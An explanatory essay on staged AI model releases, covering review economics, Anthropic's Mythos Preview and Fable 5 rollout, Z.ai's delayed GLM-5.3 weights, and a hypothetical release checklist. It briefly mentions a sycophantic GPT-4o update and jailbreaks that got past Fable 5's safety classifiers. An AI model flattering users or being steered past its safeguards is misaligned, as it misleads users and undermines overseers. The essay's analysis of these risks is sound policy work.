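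The rule also explains how small steps can escape review. If each of 20 steps has a 0.5% chance of being irreversible, reviewing one of them prevents an average loss of only $500,000, so each team correctly decides that a $5 million review isn't worthwhile. But the chance that at least one of the 20 is irreversible is about 9.5%. A single review of all 20 that cut the chance of disaster by the same one percentage point would prevent an average loss of about $9.5 million.

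A company that would pay only a tenth of the $10 billion would value the review at $1 million and skip it. Similarly, private firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt AI too quickly.

### Why the value of a review is hard to know

Engineers can investigate whether a decision is reversible by checking who controls the product and whether an earlier version still works. Accountants can estimate the cost of a delay. The loss from a disaster is much harder to estimate, but people can at least describe a scenario and put a price on it. To know d, a company would have to know how many disasters its reviews have prevented, but it can't tell a prevented disaster from a launch that was safe all along.

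It helps to split d into three parts. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a launch would end in disaster. The reviewers have a 50% chance of spotting the problem, and the company has a 50% chance of acting on their warning:

0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01

In the example, d is one percentage point. If the company is so worried about competitors that it acts on only one warning in ten, d falls to 0.2 points and the review is no longer worth doing. OpenAI, for example, launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. A company in this position could spend more on reviews and gain little. Giving reviewers the power to stop a launch might do more good and cost less.

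Ordinary statistics won't show whether reviews prevent disasters. To detect reliably that reviews cut the disaster rate from 2% to 1%, a company would need to compare about 2,300 reviewed launches with 2,300 similar unreviewed ones. No AI company has made that many major launches. The comparison would also be misleading if the company chose its most dangerous products for review, because those might go wrong more often even if the reviews worked well.

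A company can still get a rough upper limit on d by counting how often a review changes anything. If 200 reviews in a row have changed nothing, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of its reviews lead to a change. That percentage is also the upper limit on d, unless people prepare more carefully because they expect a review.

Experience can mislead a company that never does the reviews. With the original figures, skipping a review leads to a preventable $10 billion disaster with probability p × d, or about once in 1,000 launches. A company that skips 500 reviews in a row saves $2.5 billion and has about a 61% chance of seeing no such disaster. If it sees none, its executives might reasonably feel that their judgment was sound, even though the expected loss from such disasters was $5 billion.

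A company that reviews every decision can fool itself just as easily. If reviews cut the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, each one wastes $4 million on average, but the executives see a long record without disasters and credit the reviews.

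## Can an irreversible step be divided into reversible ones?

A company that can't take back a launch can often still divide it into smaller steps and stop if an early one goes badly. In a staged release like GPT-2's in 2019, somebody decides at each step whether to widen access.

A company can divide a release by user group, giving the model to security teams before the public. It can also divide the release by function, for example by letting everyone use the model for ordinary programming but not for finding software flaws. It can limit the number of requests a day or let access expire after a month unless somebody renews it. Companies usually combine several of these.

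Before the first step, the company should write down what evidence would stop it from taking the next one. A team that sees an awkward result a week before a promised launch can usually explain it away.

The earlier example of an irreversible launch gives a rough idea of what stages are worth. The product had an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 300. Suppose the company releases it to 5% of users now and to the rest in a year, unless it sees harm in the meantime. If the trial always reveals a harmful product, the staged release is worth:

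0.8 × (5 + 0.9 × 95) − 0.2 × 15 ≈ 69

| Chance that the trial reveals a harmful product | Value of the staged release |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69 |
| 50% | 44 |
| 0% | 18 |

Launching to everyone at once is worth 20, so a staged launch is slightly worse if the company learns nothing from the stages. The figures also depend on 5% of users suffering 5% of the harm, which isn't true if one user can release a pathogen.

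### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of similar ability later, after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

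About two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had accidentally published a draft post about the model through a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Rivals then knew that somebody had built such a model, and Anthropic could not undo that.

Access also spread further than Anthropic intended. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. They were still using it two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could cut off unauthorized users once it found them.

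Anthropic learned a lot about fixing software from the first step. In a progress report on May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 that the model had rated as serious in open-source software. About 91% were real flaws, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. But the maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

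Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures showing that Anthropic knew of 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, counting flaws of every severity. The security writer Bruce Schneier found this suspicious, and complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic explained that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. This is reasonable, but it means that outsiders couldn't check the results of the first step before Anthropic took the next one.

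### From selected defenders to the public

On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) noted that the first group had included too few organisations from industries such as power, water and healthcare. On June 9, the company launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners.

Anthropic had divided this launch by function as well as by user. Both products used the same model, but Fable 5's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, so the public got nearly all of the model's usefulness.

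| Step | What it could reveal | What it did reveal | What Anthropic could no longer undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7: Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | Whether the flaws were real and whether people could fix them | Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them | Rivals knew that such a model was possible |
| June 2: about 150 more organisations | Whether hospitals and utilities could use it safely | Probably little, because the public launch came a week later | Anything the new users had saved |
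| June 9: Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for partners | Whether the classifiers could withstand people trying to get past them | Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within days | Answers and code that customers had saved |

Some of the lasting effects were good. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and those fixes would have remained even if Anthropic had cancelled the model the next day.

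The first step could reveal little about the safeguards that the third depended on, because approved defenders had permission to look for flaws and so had no reason to trick a classifier. Anthropic tested the classifiers separately by offering rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. In over 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous requests, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Amazon's later jailbreak was much narrower, so it didn't contradict these results.

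### What would have stopped the next step?

Anthropic had said since April that it would wait for strong enough safeguards before a general release of the model. On May 22 it wrote that no company had them, and on June 2 that it had yet to develop them. On June 9 it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

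The change may have been genuine. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, and a project that is unfinished one week can be finished the next. But none of its earlier announcements had named a test the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence had changed or only the company's judgment of it.

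The launch also came 63 days after Project Glasswing began. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on April 7 and had the usual 90 days to fix it would have had almost four weeks left. Anthropic was therefore relying on its classifiers to protect software that defenders hadn't yet repaired.

After the government forced the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting something closer to a stopping rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic and the government might have had a narrower argument about what Amazon had found if they had agreed on such a scale before June 9. However, Anthropic promised immediate countermeasures against the worst jailbreaks without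 saying which score would make it withdraw a model.

### Stages for open weights

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can first host the model, then let selected researchers work with the weights, and only then offer them for download.

| Step | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|
| People use the model through an API | Yes |
| Approved researchers study the weights on the developer's servers | Yes |
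| Approved researchers download the weights | Only if they all cooperate and nobody has leaked a copy |
| Anyone can download the weights | No |

Only the last step is irreversible by design, but a leak can make the third irreversible too, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, researchers can still test what fine-tuning could do without receiving copies.

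Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend stages for models of intermediate danger. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. It sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if others modify the model.
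- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can only help others limit the damage. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models. They also recommend new tests whenever the release method changes, so a good result in a hosted trial wouldn't be enough to justify releasing the weights.

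The framework has no numerical boundaries between its zones. A developer has to weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and its setting against society's capacity to withstand the harm, and reach one overall judgment. This makes the framework flexible, but two developers could apply it to the same model and make opposite decisions.

Access can keep widening after the last step. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it practical to use. By its calculation, running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, even in a compressed form, took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. Few amateurs could afford that, but small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. As others find cheaper ways to run or imitate a published model, more people can use it, and the developer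 has no say in this.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. On August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

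Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for cybersecurity.

Two weeks was probably too short for defenders to do much. On average, maintainers took that long to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then had to install the fix. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it expected to go ahead with the release regardless of what its partners found. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but some of them work for Z.ai.

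### What a small trial misses

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in 100,000 uses. The chance that it never appears in a trial of 10,000 uses is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The company would need about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and somebody would still have to recognise it. If the company then launches the model to the public and people use it ten million times a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day.

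A longer trial helps, but paying experts to look for the fault is usually more efficient than waiting for ordinary users to run into it. Experts can try thousands of unusual requests in a day. But they find only the kinds of fault they think to look for, so a company needs both expert testing and a trial with ordinary users.

Early users also differ from later ones. Anthropic reported that businesses using a public model, Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fixed theirs much more slowly. If Anthropic had run its trial only with large businesses, it might have concluded that repairs would keep up with discoveries. Criminals may differ most, since one who notices a useful weakness during a trial has good reason to keep quiet until the full launch.

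Even a well-designed trial is useless if nobody has the authority to act on the result. The authority to stop the next step should belong to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. Releasing a model in stages can also make stopping harder, because each stage adds customers who rely on the model and expect the next version.

### Does selective access concentrate power?

A developer that chooses who may use its strongest model also decides whose software gets safer first. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's richest companies. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the Discord group got Mythos Preview before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, but after two months it had offered them to about 200 organisations.

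The restrictions can also protect the developer's own position. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 gives weaker answers about building advanced AI. This could hinder competitors. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the main benefits of open weights, which let people outside a few rich companies and countries study, adapt and help govern the technology.

The independent developer Simon Willison, who wasn't among the chosen partners, still thought the restriction on Mythos Preview was justified. He considered the security risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

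His argument is strongest while the restriction is short. Anthropic has since made access more systematic by letting security teams apply, from October 6, for one of three levels. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that a later version is still open only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. What began as a head start for defenders has become a permanent division between two kinds of customer. This may be the safest way to offer such a model, but then the company should publish its criteria and let people appeal against a refusal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, which would also reduce Anthropic's power over who benefits.

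### Questions for a release decision

Imagine that a company has trained Heron, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and wants to publish its weights. The best open models are about six months behind. The company could ask:

1. What would remain if we withdrew it? A hosted Heron would leave behind any attack code that users had saved. Published weights would leave behind Heron itself.
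2. What is the smallest step that would teach us something? The company hosts Heron for 60 organisations for three months, and includes hospitals and volunteer projects.
3. What will that step miss? Approved defenders won't try to misuse the model, so the company also pays experts to fine-tune Heron for attacks on its own servers.
4. What result would stop us? The company chooses two. Either the fine-tuned Heron completes a simulated attack that no downloadable model can, or maintainers have fixed fewer than half of the serious flaws it found.
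5. Who can stop us? The head of security can, and only the board can overrule her.
6. Who has to wait, and what does the delay gain? Any maintainer of widely used software can apply for access. The delay gains about six months at most, if rivals continue at their present pace.

After three months, the fine-tuned Heron fails the simulated attack, but maintainers have fixed only 40% of the flaws. The head of security stops the download. The company instead offers the public a hosted version that refuses to look for flaws, and pays for more people to make repairs.

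Three months later, maintainers have fixed 70%, and a rival has published a model about as good as Heron. The experts repeat the simulated attack with newer fine-tuning methods, and this time Heron succeeds. If the rival's model also succeeds, withholding Heron protects very few people, and the company can reasonably publish it. If only Heron succeeds, the company withholds the weights and continues to offer the hosted version.
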